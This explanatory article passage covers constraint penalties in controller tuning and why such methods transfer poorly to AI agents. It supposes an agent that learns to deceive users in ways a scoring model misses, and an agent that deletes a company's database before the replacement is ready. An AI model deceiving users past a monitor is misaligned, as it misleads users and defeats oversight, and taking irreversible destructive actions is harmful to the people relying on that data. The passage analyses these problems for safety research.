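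Penalizing violations in both the tuning objective and the controller's plans eliminated them, with performance 3% worse than the best possible. When only the controller penalized slack, the violations were large. Tuning can change the controller's objective, and with it the multipliers, so a slack weight that was large enough for an exact penalty at the start may later be too small.

The guarantee covers a single run from a known starting state, with an exact simulation. Zuliani and colleagues slightly varied the starting state in another test, where the pole had to swing up from below. The tuned controller did well in about 90% of 1,000 cases, but its cost was much higher in the rest. They have since extended the method to noisy systems with uncertain starting states.

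### Violations that nobody can measure

All these methods need a measure of how far a limit is exceeded, or at least whether it is. Some language tasks provide one. Girgis and colleagues trained language models on school maths problems, with short answers as the goal and correctness and format as constraints. A program can check both against the answer key. Their largest model solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for one trained with GDPO.

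A rule against deceiving users has no such key. Developers can train a second model to score each response for deception and limit that score, but the limit applies to the score, not to the deception itself. Suppose 10% of an agent's responses are deceptive and the scoring model detects nine in ten. Training can bring the measured rate from 9% to zero while 1% of all responses remain deceptive, and no penalty weight will reduce that 1%. A large weight may even increase it, if the agent learns to deceive in ways that the scoring model misses.

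Projection transfers no better, because it needs a model that links each action to its outcome. Chen and colleagues note that for long-term or random outcomes, a projection becomes approximate or requires a lot of computation, and that it can't be better than its model. For an agent that writes code or sends messages, the outcome may depend on what other people do weeks later.

The agent may also lack a fallback action. A chatbot can refuse a request, which is often as safe as full braking. But an agent that has deleted a company's old database before finishing the new one can't stop safely. Like the car that cruised for one second too long, it hasn't broken a limit yet but can no longer avoid breaking one. To prevent this, its designers would need to know in advance which states still allow a safe stop, which would require a model of everything the agent can affect.
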